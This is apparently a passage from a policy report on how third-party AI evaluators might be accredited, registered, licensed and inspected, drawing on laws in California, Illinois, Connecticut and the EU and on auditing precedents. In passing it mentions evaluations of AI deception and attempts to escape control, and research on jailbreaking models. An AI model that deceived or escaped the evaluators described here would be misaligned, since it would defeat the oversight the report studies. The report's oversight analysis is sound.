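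AI evaluators often have no settled method to follow. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define a good result. That can produce a test that suits the client's product, but an accreditor would have nothing to compare the test with.

Chowdhury also co-wrote the main reply to the objection. Kalkar and colleagues propose that assessors start now with what they can already verify, namely technical skill, subject knowledge and documented quality management, in proportion to the evaluator's size. Meanwhile, research bodies and measurement institutes would work on validating evaluation methods. Once a method was validated, evaluators would have to use it to be recognised for the work it covers. Recognition would extend only to defined kinds of work, so recognition for evaluating classroom tutors would not automatically cover testing cyber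 capabilities.

Other fields already require evidence that a method suits its purpose. US drug regulators expect data showing this for laboratory procedures, and nuclear regulators compare computer models of reactor accidents with experiments. METR did something similar for SWE-bench when it compared the benchmark's pass-or-fail results with what the software projects would accept.

The staged approach seems right for simple, repeatable tests. It works less well for deception or attempts to escape control, for which validated methods may be developed last. Until those methods exist, an evaluator could be accredited for its orderly records and let readers assume that the accreditation also covered its conclusions about scheming. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. An accreditor should make this disclosure a condition of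 accreditation from the start and require it to appear beside the score.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap silicone not approved for medical use. At least 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, which let the company sell its implants across the European Union. German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland to do this work, so the required oversight was formally in place.

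TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced each visit beforehand. PIP's employees hid the unapproved silicone and showed the auditors false records. TÜV Rheinland never ordered a test of the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

PIP's founder went to prison for fraud, and TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples.

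The analogy is poor in one respect, because PIP lied systematically, whereas most bad AI evaluations probably come from honest mistakes. But PIP's auditors relied on documents that the company controlled, and an accreditor that reads only an evaluator's procedures would do the same. To avoid this, the accreditor could choose a finished report without warning, draw 60 answers from the raw records and mark them again. This would not reveal whether the developer had given the evaluator a different model from the one it released. Somebody would have to check that at the developer.

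### Evidence that these checks improve results

American medical laboratories provide encouraging evidence for proficiency testing. In a 1949 survey, laboratories measured cholesterol in identical samples, and their results had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of about 24%. By the mid-1980s it had fallen to about 6%. For a true value of 200, the typical error fell from about 48 units to 12. Laboratories could see from the surveys how large their errors were, but instruments and reference methods also improved over the same period, and there was no control group to separate the effects.

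Laboratories may also try harder when they know that someone is testing them. In *Crisis in Drug Testing*, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to the 13 laboratories that did their screening, as if the samples came from patients. Some laboratories missed the cocaine in every sample that contained it, while others always found it. The laboratories did much better on samples they knew were tests. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want organisers to hide some proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work where possible. A customer could do this by commissioning an ordinary evaluation of a model whose properties the organiser already knows.

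The evidence for accreditation by itself is weaker. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon et al., 2003) reports a randomised trial in 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Over about two years, average compliance with the accreditation standards rose from 38% to 76% in the hospitals that entered the programme, and from 37% to 38% in the others. But the researchers found little or no effect on separate measures of quality, such as patient satisfaction and the state of medical records, apart from an improvement in nurses' ratings of the care.

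Accreditation clearly made those hospitals do what the accreditor measured. An AI accreditor that measured the completeness of an evaluator's files could expect more complete files. If it wants more accurate results, it should make evaluators take proficiency tests and publish their z-scores.

### Britain starts with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identified professional certification or registration of individuals as the most promising near-term way to raise quality in a market of more than 500 companies. It judged the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two options it considered, certifying firms' processes and accrediting the firms themselves.

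It raised several objections to certifying processes. Best practice was still emerging, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that did not exist, and a fixed certificate would make it harder to improve a method. The cost could also exclude small firms. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took an average of six months to a year.

Accrediting firms was difficult because their services differed so much that one set of requirements was unlikely to fit them all, and because there were few standards for accredited firms to follow. The government thought that accredited certification of firms' management systems might be the most practical step for now. This would check whether a firm runs itself consistently, but not whether its tests are valid.

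Certifying people does not remove these difficulties, because someone still has to decide what a competent evaluator should know. The government acknowledged that existing certificates were of uncertain quality and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. It also found that firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves because practical courses were lacking. But general knowledge of statistics, experimental design and professional ethics goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of a particular test, which is a good reason for certification to begin with those subjects.

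Kalkar and colleagues also propose a credential for individuals, called a Certified Evaluation Professional. They point to an existing privacy qualification that holders must renew every two years. Candidates would show in practical tests that they can both design an evaluation and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. An accreditor would check the body that issues the credential, and evaluators would need certified staff to gain official recognition.

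Progress in Britain has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the British standards body BSI among the founding members. The consortium has a year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that evaluators need from developers. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* names a professional register as a likely way for people to show that they follow the code. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* described the code, framework and map as still in progress.

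### Who already holds accreditation

Accreditors have moved faster on management systems. In November 2025, BSI announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, UKAS's first accreditation for that standard (BSI, 2025). Six other certifiers had been close behind BSI in the pilot, and twelve more had applied. UKAS said the accreditation confirms BSI's competence and impartiality in certifying organisations. It does not cover testing models. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI has since launched assurance schemes that do cover the performance of large language models.

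Some firms hold accreditation for testing AI. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme on 14 October 2026, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported, and the AI Verify Foundation, which runs it, has accredited a first group of firms. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* covers firms that test applications built on generative AI, such as a company's chatbot. The foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against published guidelines, along with its finances, track record and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months.

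The foundation warns customers that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes or risks outside its scope. Unlike in the traditional chain, the foundation sets the criteria, applies them and introduces accredited firms to possible customers, so it has an interest in those firms' success. A firm that can test a bank's chatbot for wrong answers also may not be able to test a leading model for dangerous abilities.

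Biometrics has gone further with traditional accreditation. A US government programme has accredited the laboratory iBeta under ISO/IEC 17025 to test, among other things, whether a photograph or mask can fool a face-recognition system. This works because another standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines how to carry out and report such attacks, and because anyone can see whether an attack succeeded. Singapore has proposed a comparable standard for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Accredited laboratories could then follow the same procedure, though someone would still have to show that each benchmark measures the ability its name suggests.

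## Laws that license, register or inspect evaluators

An evaluator that loses a voluntary accreditation can usually keep selling the same tests. A public authority can legally require evaluators to get approval before they work, demand their records and punish those that break the rules. It has four main tools, which people often call "licensing" without distinguishing between them.

| Tool | What the authority does | What approval or listing tells a reader |
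|---|---|---|
| Register | Lists evaluators and publishes what they disclose | Who the evaluator is and how it describes its methods |
| Voluntary designation | Approves evaluators that meet its criteria, while others may work without approval | The evaluator met the criteria when it applied |
| Required licence | Forbids unapproved evaluators to do a defined kind of work | The same, and unapproved rivals cannot legally do that work |
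| Inspection of finished work | Opens completed reports and checks the evidence behind them | An outsider may have checked this evaluator's actual results |

An evaluator with good staff and tidy procedures could be registered, designated and licensed without anyone noticing that it had published a score based on a faulty answer key. An inspector who re-marked some of the answers with a corrected key would find the mistake.

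### California's voluntary designation

California's SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, lets the state designate evaluators as independent verification organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. They must show their qualifications and disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical skill and manages its conflicts of interest.

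An IVO may accept payment from the developer it assesses at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Apollo Research already follows a similar rule. Developers can still choose which evaluator to hire again. The agency must also consider whether the IVO has any operational or management dependence on the developer. This could matter for embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic, which works in the company's offices and on its equipment. The agency would have to decide whether that counts as operational dependence.

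The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation under procedures it has yet to write. Those procedures must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards. But the agency first has to learn about a problem, and the only regular report it will receive is each IVO's annual report on its own methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. SB 813 does not require the agency to check finished evaluations.

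Under earlier drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is relevant in such a lawsuit but not conclusive, so the developer can show it to a jury and the other side can challenge its quality.

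The bill also lost a new commission that would have written standards. According to a June 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. The final law instead asks an existing agency to consider standards that others have written and to consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has few validated methods to choose from, so it may end up judging applicants mainly on their staff and paperwork. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 31 votes to 7. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records no Senate votes against the final version and an Assembly vote of 67 to 6.

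### California's compulsory register

AB 1405, which California enacted on the same day, creates a register that works partly like a licence. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

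To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits an operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must identify any standards it applies and explain its claims about the accuracy of its methods. Registration involves no test of competence, and the state publishes the information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor.

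The rules of conduct are more demanding. An auditor cannot assess a system that it helped to design or run. During an audit, nobody working on it may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company. An auditor cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had a major role in the subject of the audit. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access.

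These rules could have changed two of the cases Bak-Coleman raised about METR, if the assessments had been covered audits. The person discussing a job with Anthropic could not have done so while working on the assessment. Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI might have kept him off METR's report, depending on when he left and what he had worked on there. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The legislature dropped that ban, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer during the audit but cannot discuss one until it ends.

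Anyone can report misconduct to the state, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years.

The law's weakness is that enforcement depends heavily on complaints. The auditor must give its report to the company, but neither has to publish it, so outsiders may never see it. A company that has bought a lenient audit has no reason to complain. The most useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's own staff.

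The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but an accountant can follow those standards and still know little about testing a language model.

At a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, which Citizen Portal covered, the California Chamber of Commerce said that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust". The chamber speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the enacted law partly supports its point, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI auditors to the auditors who check companies' accounts, but those auditors have a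 body of accepted rules that AI evaluation mostly lacks.

### Connecticut's pilot and Illinois's compulsory audits

Connecticut is starting with a trial. Kalkar and colleagues report that HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the Department of Consumer Protection designate up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies do not have to take part, but those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" for use in civil cases. The limit of five makes the evaluators easier to supervise, but the department may have to turn away good applicants, and companies that want the legal benefit will have few evaluators to choose from.

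Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when it enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but the Act does not require it to test the model. Because developers write their own frameworks, the auditor could accurately report compliance if a developer set a lax threshold for dangerous abilities and followed it.

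Illinois does not approve auditors in advance. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Republican senator John Curran objected that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Legislators then added qualifications. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Anthropic, which will probably face these audits, helped shape the rules for them, as it was among the organisations that proposed or requested amendments. The industry group TechNet still complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists Curran among the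 bill's sponsors.

The Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It does not ban auditors who have personal ties to the developer or recently worked there, but the audit report must disclose the team's conflicts of interest. The report must also name everyone involved and carry the lead auditor's signature.

Auditors gain most from the rule on access. A developer must give them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. The developer can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict their notes. Anthropic and OpenAI had no legal duty to provide such access when they agreed to host embedded evaluators.

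The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and must describe each redaction and give the reason for it. The state receives the same redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no provision gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. Without the full report, officials would struggle to tell whether an auditor overlooked a problem or the developer redacted it.

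A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company covered, these maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state requires audits but gives no one the job of checking them, and the law's section on audits sets no procedure for inspecting or disqualifying a careless auditor.

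### Bills that would issue licences

Kalkar and colleagues list three proposals that had not become law as of October 2026:

- **Ohio HB 628**, introduced in December 2025, would let the Attorney General license evaluators that apply. Each would choose which risks to assess. It could lose the licence if it stopped being independent or its methods became obsolete.
- **The Great American AI Act**, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state laws.
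- **The FRONTIER AI Act**, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce.

The two federal proposals would require a licence for the most important work, while Ohio's licence would be optional. Under all three, the state or federal government would decide who qualifies. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, which Kalkar and colleagues say would let the government act on an evaluation only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

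### Outside evaluators in the European Union

The European Union does not license evaluators of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

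There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluators if it shows that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through a full risk assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

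The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. It also gives a developer some reason to set demanding qualifications or offer unattractive terms, because the developer can proceed without an outside evaluator if its search fails. The developer judges whether applicants qualify, so the European Commission would need to examine the call for evaluators and the rejected applications to detect such tactics.

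The Commission can also choose evaluators itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to assess compliance when the developer's information is not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The experts must have relevant technical expertise, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act leaves the selection procedure to separate Commission rules. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

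Requiring experts to be independent of every provider, not just the developer under assessment, would exclude anyone who consults for one of that developer's competitors. California's and Illinois's laws do not clearly exclude such experts. In a small field, the requirement may also leave the Commission with few people who have tested a leading model from the inside.

### How the US inspects auditors of company accounts

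Congress created the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the board has inspected finished audits for more than twenty years. Before that, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a rival firm, Deloitte, had reviewed Andersen's quality controls favourably. The board is a nonprofit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, and companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees.

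An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company, so registration works as a licence. Every year the board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They usually concentrate on the parts where mistakes are most likely. If they find serious failings, the board can fine the firm or revoke its registration.

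The board's main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Its staff reported 34% for 2021, 40% for 2022, 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. An opinion can be correct even if the auditor did too little work, so these figures do not show how many companies published false accounts. They also overstate the rate among all audits, because inspections focus on risky ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 audits are risky and 40% of those are deficient, compared with 5% of the other 800. The overall rate is 12%, but an inspector who looks only at the risky audits will find 40%.

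We cannot tell from the figures alone whether inspection makes audits better. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the US, comparing auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments had refused to allow it. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the result is encouraging because the auditors differed in what they told investors.

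The board has also had failures. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired former board staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of its partners then revised the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI evaluators would face the same risk, because people in the field move easily between employers. It could reduce that risk by choosing which evaluations to examine shortly before each visit. The public also sees only part of what the board's inspectors find, because the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

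Inspection could change the calculation for the evaluator in the earlier example, for which leniency stopped paying once the chance of being caught passed 7.5%. Suppose an inspector opens one report in ten and recognises leniency half the time. The chance of catching a given lenient report is only 5%, so leniency still pays. If the inspector opens one in five, the chance rises to 10% and leniency no longer pays. Repeated leniency is riskier for the evaluator. Even when the inspector opens only one report in ten, the chance of catching at least one of 20 lenient reports is

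1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would be a nonprofit like the accounting board, and the government would give final approval to its standards, as the SEC does for the board's. They would keep it outside government so that it could change its methods as quickly as private companies do. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which such a body might oversee, though according to the paper, contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

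The proposal also calls for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, with public results. This needs no new law and would give readers some information while legislators decide whether to create a permanent body, but the analysts could not force an auditor to hand over confidential files.

The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues describe would inspect a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, those with serious consequences and those that drew credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator with an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the evaluator would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its designation. The body would not carry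 out evaluations itself, because it would then be judging its competitors.

They would also send the full report, including confidential material, to the oversight body. This would fix a weakness in the Illinois law, under which officials may see only what the developer does not redact. An inspector with the full report could check both the evaluator's reasoning and the developer's redactions.

Inspecting AI evaluators would still be harder than inspecting financial auditors. An auditor can confirm a bank balance with the bank, and accounting standards specify what evidence is enough. If an AI evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, an inspector may find that the evaluator kept good records and still not know whether the conclusion is right. Inspection could begin with errors that another competent person can confirm, such as wrong scores, missing test runs and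 undisclosed ties.

### What law can secure and what it can spoil

Law can make evaluators' independence enforceable. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and a developer that dislikes a voluntary evaluation can withdraw without announcing it. A legal duty removes those options for the work it covers. Law can also apply the same conflict-of-interest rule to every evaluator, so that strict evaluators do not lose business to rivals with looser rules.

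The same powers can entrench a few approved firms. US regulators began designating credit rating agencies in 1975, and by early 2003 mergers had left only three. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, more than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing public companies, as Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011. The firms that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed, so quality rose as competition fell. An AI regime could lose good small evaluators if its costs are high. The state of California estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors split even the lower amount equally, each would pay $100,000 a year.

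A legal standard can also stay in force after the method it requires has stopped being useful. If a law had required the ARC-AGI-3 test, the results would now reveal little about the limits of the best model's abilities, because GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on it with an adapted setup. SB 813 tries to prevent this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly, and Ohio's bill would let the state withdraw a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete. Both depend on officials noticing in time that a method is out of date. A law can also fix which risks evaluators focus on. Illinois's Act covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which leaves out most cases of discrimination or bad medical advice. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluators trained and funded for catastrophic risks will neglect these everyday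 harms.

Political pressure is a danger even for a body outside the government. The SEC removed the accounting board's chair in 2021, and another chair left in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new leadership. House Republicans also tried in 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. An AI overseer could face similar pressure if its inspectors criticised an evaluator that the government favoured. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the overseer from political changes and from limits on public funding and salaries. But too much protection would make a bad overseer hard to remove.

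Protection from lawsuits is the easiest of these dangers to write into a bill. The Great American AI Act draft would shield an evaluator that was merely careless, so the evaluator would lose less by issuing a bad report. Some protection is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise threaten a small evaluator with a lawsuit it cannot afford to fight. Brundage and colleagues favour limited "safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing, available only to auditors that follow established practice and written to avoid a gap in liability. Shielding developers is harder to defend. If passing an audit protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would want an auditor that was sure to pass it, and injured people would bear the losses if the auditor was lenient.

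### Publishing without approval

None of the enacted laws clearly requires an evaluator to get approval before it tests a public model and publishes the score.

| Law or proposal | Status | Can an evaluator without approval still publish its own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Yes; designation is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Yes, unless the work is a covered audit |
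| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | Yes; the pilot is voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes; the rules concern the auditor a developer hires |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Yes; the licence would be voluntary |
| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER AI Act | Draft and bill | Probably; the licences are for the assessments they provide for |
| EU code of practice | In use | Yes; it requires no licence |

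AB 1405 is the hardest case. Its definition clearly covers a firm that a developer pays to check its compliance with state law and clearly excludes an ordinary benchmark, but evaluations between these two are difficult to classify. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an evaluator that examined whether a developer's internal controls met its framework could be conducting a covered audit, even without a fee. METR's reviews of Anthropic come close to this. A court might protect such a review as free speech, but the agency could spare evaluators this uncertainty by stating that unpaid research and journalism do not require registration.

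The EU's code gives independent evaluators some protection. Developers that sign it promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing personal data. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days after learning of a finding.

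In the US, voluntary designation may not stay optional in practice. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step towards infrastructure for future audit requirements. If later laws or large customers accept only designated evaluators, evaluators without designation will keep the right to publish but may lose paid work. A developer that already has to host an approved auditor may see little reason to give anyone else access before release.

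## What small evaluators can afford and what is proposed for them

Many of the checks that make an evaluator credible cost about the same regardless of its size. Suppose accreditation visits, security checks and insurance come to $20,000 a year. That would be 0.1% of a large evaluator's $20 million budget, but nearly 7% of a three-person group's $300,000 budget. The small group also needs the checks more, because readers who have never heard of it cannot judge it by its record.

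A small evaluator's position is weakest when it has no university or government behind it and can test only the models that any customer can buy. It then has to pay for its own computing, bear its own legal risk and find its own reviewers. But if it has signed no evaluation contract with a developer, it doesn't have to accept redactions, which is an advantage over METR and Apollo Research.

### Computing costs

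A single run over a demanding set of agent tasks can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost, as of June 2026, to run three leading models once on each of five benchmarks. The costs per task below are calculated from those totals.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one run | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715–$935 | $1.43–$1.87 |
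| SWT-bench | 500 | $460–$810 | $0.92–$1.62 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64–$674 | $1.19–$12.48 |
| GAIA | 165 | $122–$1,305 | $0.74–$7.91 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641–$2,270 | $1.24–$4.39 |

Averaging five runs costs an evaluator five times as much as a single run, and the cost of each run depends heavily on the model. According to *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards, testing Claude Fable 5 cost $3,272 and testing DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44. A small group can therefore test cheap models thoroughly but may be able to afford only one run of the most capable ones, which matter most for safety.

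Cost also depends on the harness. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent setups. A group that picks the cheapest setup may underestimate the model, as happened when ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a minimal harness.

Small evaluators can reduce the cost of testing. *FutureSim* (2026) tested leading models through subscriptions of about $220 a month, and suggests that paying for the same work by the token might have cost ten times as much. Shi and colleagues stop a run once its outcome looks clear. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved about 30% of the tokens and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. But their method learns from records of other agents attempting the same tasks, so it cannot help a group that has just written its own test.

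More funding would not remove every limit on evaluators. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some evaluators with pre-release access get days instead of weeks. They often share one API connection with other testers, and its usage caps rule out large tests.

### Fees, security and insurance

Accreditors commonly charge for each day an assessor works, and an evaluator must also pay its own staff to write procedures and prepare records. Singapore's scheme for AI testers is free, but a new evaluator has little money or track record to show when it applies.

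Security rules matter mainly to evaluators that handle a developer's secrets. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that approves evaluators to check their physical security, computer security and staff. A team that works from home might fail these checks. They also suggest "data vaults", controlled systems where evaluators can examine sensitive material but can copy little of it. A vault would spare a small team the cost of a secure office, but the team would depend on whoever runs the vault. A group that tests only a public model needs neither a secure office nor a vault.

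Insurance for AI evaluators has no established price. Fathom found that it is mostly unsettled who would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and later caused harm, so insurers have little basis for setting premiums. Shea Brown of BABL AI wants policies designed for AI auditors to replace general professional cover. Until those exist, a small group may have to limit itself to work that nobody would sue over or take on work that could expose it to a large claim.

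### Legal risk

Developers' terms of use are written to stop misuse, but they can also forbid honest safety tests. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited methods such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). They knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Because such suspensions came without refunds, the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars.

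In the US, a company could also sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical locks. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking after the newspaper investigated the company's models for a copyright case. Three people with no institution probably could not afford lawyers as the newspaper could.

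These examples are more than two years old, and the researchers drew partly on informal conversations among people who had chosen to do this work. A more recent attempt ran into similar problems. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) created simulated users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances to test whether chatbots give different people different health advice. They could not reset the chatbots to a known starting point, and terms of service, usage limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing. The models also changed without traceable version numbers, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

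Switching to an API would have made the work easier, but the API might lack the memory and personal data that shape a chatbot's answers. Several team members worked at MIT or Johns Hopkins, so affiliation with a well-known university does not remove these obstacles.

### An unknown name

According to Fathom, a Fortune 100 company that needs an AI evaluation calls one of a few well-known evaluators. Being known can also help evaluators get access. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of joining its access programmes, while people without connections might get no reply. Little-known evaluators then get less access, produce less striking results and stay unknown. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker added that less established researchers may fear losing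 the chance of a job at the company they criticise.

### Twelve African projects

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published a study of evaluators that rely on other people's infrastructure. Their framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), distinguishes two kinds of power. Design authority is control over what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing resources, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

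Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources and for how long. Adequacy means the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people use the system. Independence means the evaluator can choose its targets, publish, and repeat the work without anyone else's approval.

The researchers screened more than 200 sources from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 and kept 12 projects. Three of the researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

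| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | African | Sunbird AI (speech recognition), SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | High |
| African | Partly African | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African | External | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark, a review of AI in universities | In their own analysis only |
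| Partly African | External | Kenya's part in the 2025 test of AI agents | Minimal |
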